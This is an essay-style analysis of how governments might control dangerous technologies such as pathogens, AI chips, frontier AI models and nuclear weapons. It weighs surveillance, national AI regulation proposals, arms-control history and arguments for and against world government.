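The United States licenses people to work with the most dangerous pathogens. It tightened the rules after someone posted anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. Laboratories must register, and federal agencies vet their staff. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such rules. People can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules mostly cover samples, although the information needed to make a pathogen is increasingly important. Vetting also misses people. The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax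 letters was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory.

Making a biological weapon still requires skill. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and harmed nobody, apparently because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Licensing and DNA screening can make such failures more common, but they can't give governments the kind of control over biology that governments have over plutonium.

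Software is even harder to control, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad in seconds. Bostrom mentions that several US agencies tried and failed to stop researchers from publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s.

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than software but harder than uranium. They are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and running many of them together takes a data centre and a lot of electricity. Gan cites research arguing that governments can detect and monitor computing power on this scale. But unlike plutonium, the chips have thousands of legitimate buyers, and a customer abroad can use them over the internet without importing them.

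American rules now cover some of this remote use. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in countries including China. A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a customer.

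Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that party and committee leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill. The bills had not become law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to sell there. Enforcement is harder than writing the rules. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China.

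Chip controls would have two other problems even if nobody smuggled chips. Programmers keep finding ways to train AI models with less computing power, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. A finished model is also a file that can be stolen, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing such files from American companies. Chip controls can delay a rival, but a rival who steals a model avoids most of the delay.

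### When many can attack many

In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes, who writes on national security law, and Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, ask what role the state still has when so many dangerous tools are hard to control. They argue that harming strangers on a large scale once required an army, and that individuals far away posed little threat. Computer networks, biotechnology and drones weaken both limits, so many people can attack many others from almost anywhere.

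One example is Luis Mijangos, a hacker in California who infected people's computers, spied on them through their webcams and blackmailed women and girls for sexual pictures. He had more than 200 victims and could reach them all from home. Police patrols could not have protected them, and the police caught him only after he had hurt them.

Wittes and Blum think the state is still necessary but can no longer provide security largely on its own. Internet companies, software makers and laboratory suppliers often see an attack before the police do, and can stop it more cheaply. Wittes and Blum therefore want governments to use licences, liability and regulation to make these companies do some of this work. Under the American policy on DNA screening, for example, the supplier checks the order but the government decides what counts as a proper check.

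Wittes and Blum also argue that not every gain in security reduces liberty. Mijangos's victims were less free because nobody had protected them, and better policing of computer networks might have left them with more privacy. Surveillance can still threaten liberty, so Wittes and Blum want to judge each measure by its effect on both security and liberty.

This division of labour seems sensible for crimes like Mijangos's, where stopping nine attacks in ten would be a great success. It is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where a single successful attack could kill millions. Hanson's doubt about whether small groups are becoming deadlier applies here too, because Mijangos seriously harmed many people but killed nobody.

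### Bostrom's freedom tag

According to Bostrom, a state that had to stop every attack would need preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing one. To show how far this could go, he imagines a tag that everyone wears around the neck and gives it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag."

The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the recording and may ask the wearer to explain, or may send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities unless an investigator needs them. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings.

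Tagging eight billion people at about $140 each per year would cost $1.1 trillion a year, slightly less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom says that if the price fell to that level, the system would plausibly save money overall because it would also prevent ordinary crime, but he doesn't estimate that it would cost this little.

The harm to innocent people depends on how often the AI system wrongly flags them. In a country of 100 million people where one person in a million is planning mass murder, there are 100 plotters. If the AI flags 99 per cent of them and one innocent person in a thousand, it flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Someone it flags then has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

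A second check would help a great deal. If officials correctly clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and wrongly clear 1 per cent of the plotters, about 1,000 innocent people and 98 plotters remain, or about ten innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. In this country, that ratio would mean imprisoning nearly 10,000 innocent people.

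The two plotters who escape are a bigger problem. If each can destroy a city, the country loses two cities, but if either can start a pandemic that kills billions, the system has to stop all 100. To have a 99 per cent chance of doing that, it could miss no more than one plotter in 10,000. The easiest way to miss fewer is to flag people on weaker evidence, which brings back the false alarms. Detection would be especially hard in biology, because someone preparing an attack may use the same equipment and techniques as someone developing a vaccine.

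Bostrom wants governments to consider building such a system before they need it, because it would take many years to set up, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. A government could build the system, leave most of it switched off, and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government turns the system on.

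Bostrom says almost nothing else about the dangers, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh them. But judging whether the tags are worth having requires weighing both. If the tags would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 to 1 per cent, and a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as devastation, they would be worth having only if they added less than 18 percentage points to the chance of such a tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither change in risk, and nobody else has good figures for them.

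He also suggests much milder measures, such as tracking important laboratory equipment, vetting more staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that customers don't need their own machines. These would protect against fewer dangers, but governments could adopt them now without watching everyone, and they would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government AI project

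Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model discussed earlier, made an influential case for national control of AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays he published after leaving OpenAI. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow soon after. He predicted that the US government would start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028.

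Much of his argument concerned secrecy. He thought AI companies protected their models and research so badly that China could easily steal them, and that only a government could help the companies resist a determined foreign intelligence service. He also didn't want the head of a private company to control a technology that might decide wars, and thought a military chain of command with constitutional checks would be safer. He argued that if the United States kept a comfortable lead, it could use some of that lead time to work on safety.

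He thought the companies would probably stay private but work to the government's requirements, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they build weapons for the Defense Department.

No such project existed in early December 2026, although his deadline hadn't passed. AI has advanced about as quickly as he expected, and the summer's break-ins made his worries about security look reasonable. But a secret project would lose some of the checks that exist now. OpenAI's disclosure, which a classified laboratory might not have made, led Anthropic to search its own records. A government racing China would also have its own reasons to cut corners on safety.

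### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants the companies to stay private and the government to have the power to stop them. In the essay in which he announced Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that it would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models:

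- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new model's risks when it starts to train the model or use it internally, without waiting for its release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
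- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do.
- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, and longer if an agency decided so, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set levels of capability that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say what the levels should be.

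He thinks good practices spread partly through competition, since rivals copy whatever helps Anthropic recruit. But the strongest reason to involve the state is that one company that refuses these practices could endanger everyone, which is why he wants them required by law, as in aviation and medicine.

The law's waiting period would probably be easier to enforce than its pacing rule. Gan sets out what a regulator would have to observe under different rules for slowing AI. To enforce a delay like the waiting period, the regulator must know which model a company's researchers are using. It can't learn this by counting chips, but embedded evaluators might be able to find out. To enforce the pacing rule, somebody would have to estimate the danger, as with Gan's risk ceiling.

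A legal power also achieves little without enough people to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different plan, in which the government must test each advanced model, but a company may release it if the tests aren't finished by a deadline. Suppose five companies each produce six advanced models a year, and a team needs six weeks to test one. The government would need four teams. If it had only two, nearly half of the models could be released untested. The institute suggests that with only about five companies to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

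The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts they are strong enough. A company could write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little, and somebody has to decide whether a report is good enough. He adds that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

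Other critics reject the approach as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause because he thinks people can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

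Sacks, the White House adviser, objects from the other direction and repeats his charge of regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him arguing that Amodei's rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses building many small custom models could not.

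Suppose testing a model costs $20 million. That is 0.04 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Amodei's proposal exempts the smaller company, though Sacks would be right if the law applied to both. An earlier plan from Anthropic gives an idea of where the threshold might be. It covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train (Quartz, 2026). For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same test would cost 4 per cent of revenue.

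Exempting small models answers much of the charge that regulation protects large companies from competition, but it leaves a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and change. A law that covered every dangerous small model would be more complete, but it would also do more to protect large companies from competition. Large companies may have other motives for supporting regulation. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) notes that both companies were calling for regulation as they prepared to sell shares to the public, when it helped to look like cautious leaders.

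In September, Sacks had made a different argument, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He added that they already had good reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models.

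Sacks is right that the leading companies could slow down without a new law, and Anthropic has since done so briefly. But even a joint pause by the top two would gain little more time than the next company needed to catch up. At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace but couldn't achieve it alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because of the judgment-proof problem.

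Under Amodei's proposal, a company that obeyed the new law could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable care. This counts against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking protection would normally want compliance to shield it from lawsuits.

### American law in December 2026

None of Amodei's five parts is federal law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that the United States has no comprehensive law on developing or using AI. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to block a release.

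The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary too, but existing law still applies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Unlike a private evaluator, the commission can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

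Some states have gone further than the federal government, including California, which has rules on safety plans and incident reports. Others have retreated. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Congress has not passed a law that overrides them.

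The main federal bill on the safety of advanced models is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting states keep stricter rules, which Amodei also wants.

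Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump opposes binding rules on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, might win that many votes. For now, the federal government can stop a company from shipping advanced chips to China, but it has no general power to stop an American company from using such chips to train a dangerous model.

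## Where national control fails

Even if Congress gave the government that power, it would end at the border. An American law can't stop a company in China from training a dangerous model, or a later American government from building one for its army. Governments have created most of the largest technological dangers so far, and no government can order another to give them up. An authority above nations might be able to, but some writers think it would be more dangerous than the weapons it controlled.

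### Governments as a source of danger

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is kept up to date, estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, and the number of warheads available to armed forces is now rising again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), reports that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

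The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two countries free of such limits for the first time since 1972. Shortly before it expired, Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could add hundreds of weapons to their deployed forces within weeks and double those forces within a few years.

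Governments have also come close to using these weapons by mistake. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a series of close calls, and its co-author Aghlani (2015) counts 13 between 1962 and 2002. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. The Week's *Nuclear near-misses* recounts how an officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, resisted the captain's pressure to attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

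The American system failed too. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces a November 1979 false report of a Soviet attack to what was apparently a routine computer test. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that some bomber crews started their engines after another false warning in June 1980.

People disagree about what these incidents prove, since in every case somebody caught the error. If each of the 13 had a 5 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear strike, the chance that at least one would have done so was 49 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 12 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. But several of the outcomes depended on one person's judgement, which is a poor safeguard for a weapon that a government otherwise controls so tightly.

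A government can also create a hazard in secret after promising not to, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping them. By 1974 its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid a new and larger weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on Soviet germ weapons at the peak, and that the military kept tonnes of smallpox virus. Outsiders have never been able to check all his figures, but they know the programme was huge. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992.

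Aum Shinrikyo's germ programme, by contrast, had a small team led by a former graduate student in virology, and it killed nobody. A programme with thousands of times as many staff is a stronger reason to worry about engineered pandemics than Aum is.

This comparison covers a period when only large organisations could make such weapons. If a few people could make them, as in Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability, small groups would matter much more because, unlike governments, they have no cities to lose in retaliation. But strengthening governments against small groups can make wars between governments worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

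### The security dilemma

Soviet and American leaders could have built these arsenals without wanting a war. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. A country that fears its neighbour buys weapons to protect itself. The neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for protection, so it buys more too, and both end up poorer and no safer.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to build a new weapon, and both would like it best if neither did. Each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

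| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

A country that is certain the other will hold back should do the same, since 4 is better than 3. But if it thinks the chance of this is only 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and building is worth 2.6, so it builds. With these numbers, each country needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Two governments that prefer peace can therefore start an arms race simply because each doubts that the other will hold back.

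Inspections help even if they don't make anyone more trusting. If they would reveal cheating early enough for the victim to respond, being cheated might be worth 1 instead of 0, and each country would need to be only a little more than half sure that the other wouldn't cheat.

Weapons that are plainly defensive would help too, as the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978, but they are hard to find among nuclear forces. Even a missile shield could threaten a rival, because it might stop the few of the rival's missiles that survived a first strike, making such a strike safe for the attacker. The United States is planning such a shield, the Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, warns of a self-reinforcing cycle in which great powers protect themselves in ways that make everyone feel less secure.

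### Herz and Deudney on the size of a safe state

Herz went further in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He argued that people accept a government's authority largely because it protects them, and that the kind of political unit able to protect them changes with weapons. A medieval lord could protect people behind castle walls. Once cannons could break those walls, only a larger state with defended frontiers could protect them, and people came to think of such states as the natural units of politics.

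Herz called these frontiers a "hard shell". Blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened the shell, and he thought nuclear missiles made it useless, since an enemy could destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. Even the most powerful states in history were now completely exposed. Von Neumann had made a similar point about political scale two years earlier, but Herz explained why it undermined the state's claim to obedience.

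As colonies became independent, the number of nation-states roughly doubled in the few decades after Herz predicted that they would lose ground to something larger. In 1968 Herz conceded that the territorial state was proving more durable than he had expected, partly because nuclear weapons were too destructive for governments to use in ordinary disputes. He had been right that a state could no longer physically shield its people from nuclear attack, but wrong to infer that people would abandon it. Deterrence gave them another kind of protection, though it lasts only as long as the other side's leaders are rational and its computers work.

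The political scientist Daniel Deudney developed the argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people need protection from both anarchy and its opposite, a government with unlimited power. Anarchy becomes more dangerous as people become able to do one another more harm, more quickly. Separate states could be tolerably safe without a common government when armies took months to cross a continent, but not now that missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour.

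Deudney wants states to bind one another rather than submit to a single powerful state, which would replace one danger with the other. The American founders did something similar when they divided power between the states and a federal government. For nuclear weapons, his approach would mean very deep cuts and shared control of what remained, so that no single leader could launch a war quickly. This is a good answer to people who see only a choice between anarchy and empire. But the American states had recently fought on the same side, and it is much harder to explain how rivals would agree to this.

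### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed something close to it in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group to work out how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking.

Lilienthal's group rejected a simple ban with inspections. The same plants can make material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what a government intended. The group proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant under national control would break the rules whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized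 those on its territory, it would still need time to make bombs, and other countries would have plants on theirs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy those they had, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

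The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each government asked the other to take the risk of going first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without being able to check whether the Soviets were building any. Baruch's penalties made agreement harder, and so did the American decision to test two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations.

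But a better negotiator might not have changed the result. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let an authority with a Western majority run Soviet mines. The proposal faced a circular problem that von Neumann later described. Countries could create a strong enough authority only after settling the conflicts that made them need one.

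### Bostrom's case for global governance

Bostrom thinks the world can't count on escaping this circle in time. Preventive policing within each country wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another, and one country that refused to police itself could let a fatal pandemic start. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses in order to protect a constitutional right to privacy. He therefore argues that some dangers require both thorough policing and an institution that can make every government take part.

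Such an institution could easily prevent a "safe first strike." It could order countries to dismantle their weapons, and it could send inspectors wherever necessary. It might also keep some nuclear weapons itself, in case a country tried to rebuild its own.

Bostrom asks for a narrower power than the phrase "world government" suggests. The institution would have to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, but it wouldn't need to set taxes or run schools. His argument doesn't require it to be democratic either. He notes that a dominant superpower could in theory fill this role by imposing its will in an emergency. This is an uncomfortable consequence of considering only catastrophic risk.

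He cites the Cold War against the suggestion that governments could wait until the danger is obvious. Everyone accepted that nuclear war could happen at any time, and he estimates that eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Governments still managed only limited cuts over several decades, and a new danger might leave them only months to act.

This is good evidence that governments act slowly, but it also counts against Bostrom's solution. Governments that couldn't agree to give up some weapons when the danger was plain are even less likely to accept a permanent authority over them because of a danger that may never arrive. Bostrom acknowledges that the authority could become a single point of failure, captured by an interest group or an ideology that prevented anyone from trying an alternative.

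### Racing to build superintelligence

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and use its lead to work on safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would try to stop this. A country close to building AI far beyond human ability might soon be able to dominate its rivals, so they would have strong reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It recommends that governments make the threat explicit, keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete in less destabilising ways.

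Sabotaging a rival's AI project would be a form of self-balancing among states, since one country's bid for dominance would provoke others to stop it. But the saboteur would have to act before the dangerous AI exists, on uncertain evidence about a rival's laboratory, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. The saboteur might act too late to stop the project, or bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake and start the war it was trying to avoid. Even successful sabotage might delay the project by only a few months if the researchers still have their methods and can find other chips.

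Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country racing to build superintelligent AI to protect its security and freedom could lose both. People who want to race usually assume that such AI would give its owner overwhelming military power. If that is true, they argue, a rival might go to war rather than lose the race. Racing would also leave less time to make the AI controllable, and if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy.

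They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the table above, and that both would prefer to hold back if each could be confident in the other. This assumes that governments take the danger of losing control seriously. A leader who thought the danger negligible might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and the agreement would then need a penalty for breaking it as well as better inspections.

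Many people who build AI want governments to create the means for such restraint. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would not commit anyone to a pause, but without them a government would have to take its rival's word that it had slowed down.

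### What one country can achieve alone

National rules could still do a great deal to slow a race among companies in the same country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that would share the harm from a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. When they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, the same time as a single company at full speed in Gan's model. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

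A foreign rival would undermine this. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper (Gan 2026), adds a country that starts six months behind and learns partly by copying the leader. By the paper's figures, a follower that never slowed down would finish within about four years, well before a leader that took 69 months. The more careful country would then be exposed to whatever its rival had built.

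Even modest rules can backfire in the model. Gan finds that a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leading country's own AI but raises the danger to the world as a whole. So does a delay before companies use a new AI system for research, which resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and two countries are running highly dangerous systems instead of one. This result depends on many assumptions about how AI will develop, and other countries might copy a rule that worked well at home. But it is a serious problem for anyone who judges a national law only by its effect on national companies.

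### How long a pause could last

Gan then asks whether the two countries could agree to stop together, using the example of Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and check data centres, and companies would train models only at sites the inspectors had audited.

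Such an agreement holds only if a country that discovers cheating still has time to respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips, so the time needed for the same project would fall every month, reaching 5.7 months after two years.

In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once this period falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also carried out safety research that the other could verify, the agreement could last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be worth more to them. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend the agreement to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost would make it impossible from the start.

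Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on new chips. Gan assumed what each outcome would be worth to the two governments, so the exact dates aren't predictions. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets useful in a war, such as where to aim a missile at the data centre whose chips they are counting. That risk has stopped many arms agreements.

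### Caplan on lasting tyranny

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what might follow if governments solved these problems by creating an authority that none of them could resist.

Totalitarian governments have seldom fallen to revolts by their own people. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened because later leaders no longer wanted to accept what it took to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Gorbachev lost control of his reforms, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets.

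Caplan thinks these changes happened mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A government could shut out the world to prevent this, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind and might eventually lose a war. A totalitarian world government would have no such problem, because officials would have nothing to compare it with and no foreign army could exploit its stagnation. It might also use new technology to deal with succession, such as brain scans to keep secret doubters out of high office or drugs that let a dictator live for centuries.

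He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses.

They can still be compared with the danger that a world government might prevent. At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe over a thousand years is 63 per cent. A world government that halved the rate would lower this by 24 percentage points, to 39 per cent. By Caplan's figures, it would also raise the chance of lasting tyranny by about 25 points. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the benefit and the harm would almost cancel. At a rate of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over the same period would be below 10 per cent, and even perfect protection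 wouldn't justify the added risk of tyranny.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but if it later went wrong, nobody would be left outside to help. Somin similarly argues in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* that people can escape a bad national government by moving abroad, but could not leave a world government.

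Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, objects that people who study catastrophes focus too much on the risks of government and too little on those of anarchy. That is a fair criticism of anyone who considers only one of these risks. Caplan does accept that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated the problems that seemed to demand drastic action.

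### Whether a world state would add to the danger

Caplan treats tyranny as something people might accept in exchange for safety from other catastrophes. Tabarrok argues that they wouldn't get that safety. In the section of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on Bostrom's proposals, he claims that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall.

His evidence is that governments have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the people then alive, and the Khmer Rouge killed a large share of the population while governing Cambodia. A world state would need to keep power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush opponents and block inventions that might create rivals. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's version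 would already need AI to run the freedom tags, and might keep nuclear weapons.

Tabarrok also doubts that a world state would use its power well. National governments can already tax pollution within their borders, but many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because small, organised groups benefit. A world state could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people, each of whom would have even less reason to notice.

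Several readers replied that Tabarrok had treated Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Bostrom says that the danger of black balls is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them. Tabarrok answered that the paper's summary for policymakers does call for worldwide surveillance as a general protection against some inventions, and that he thinks this would fail even if survival were all that mattered. Both descriptions are accurate. Bostrom is partly to blame for the disagreement, because he put his most drastic conclusion in the summary, where busy readers will see it without the qualifications.

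Another reply was that governments could use unusual powers only for particular activities, and only until better defences made those powers unnecessary. This is the right kind of answer, though temporary powers often become permanent.

Tabarrok shows that a government can't be trusted to protect people just because it has the power to. His historical evidence is weaker support for the claim that a world authority would increase total risk. Many of the deaths he cites occurred in conquests and wars between rival powers, which a world authority would be meant to prevent. Most of his argument also concerns one extreme form of world authority. An agency that only inspected uranium plants would have far fewer opportunities to persecute people. Tabarrok accepts that international monitoring of nuclear technology has helped, and that moderate oversight of this kind could reduce risk.

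### Cremer and Kemp on democratic control

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, worry about the "Stomp Reflex", in which a frightened government uses an emergency to take powers that it then keeps. This can happen long before anyone creates a world state. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions became a basis for much of the country's later surveillance. Governments could use a threat of human extinction to justify almost any measure.

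Nuclear weapons have already had this effect in the United States. Because the country might have to respond within minutes, it gave the president sole authority to launch them. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. The weapons also greatly expanded official secrecy, which did little to keep other countries from building bombs.

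Cremer and Kemp add that surveillance would often give power to the wrong institutions, because the armies and large companies that do the watching also create many of the hazards. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after accounting for severity. This is suggestive, though a government may also take more powers when it expects a disaster to go badly.

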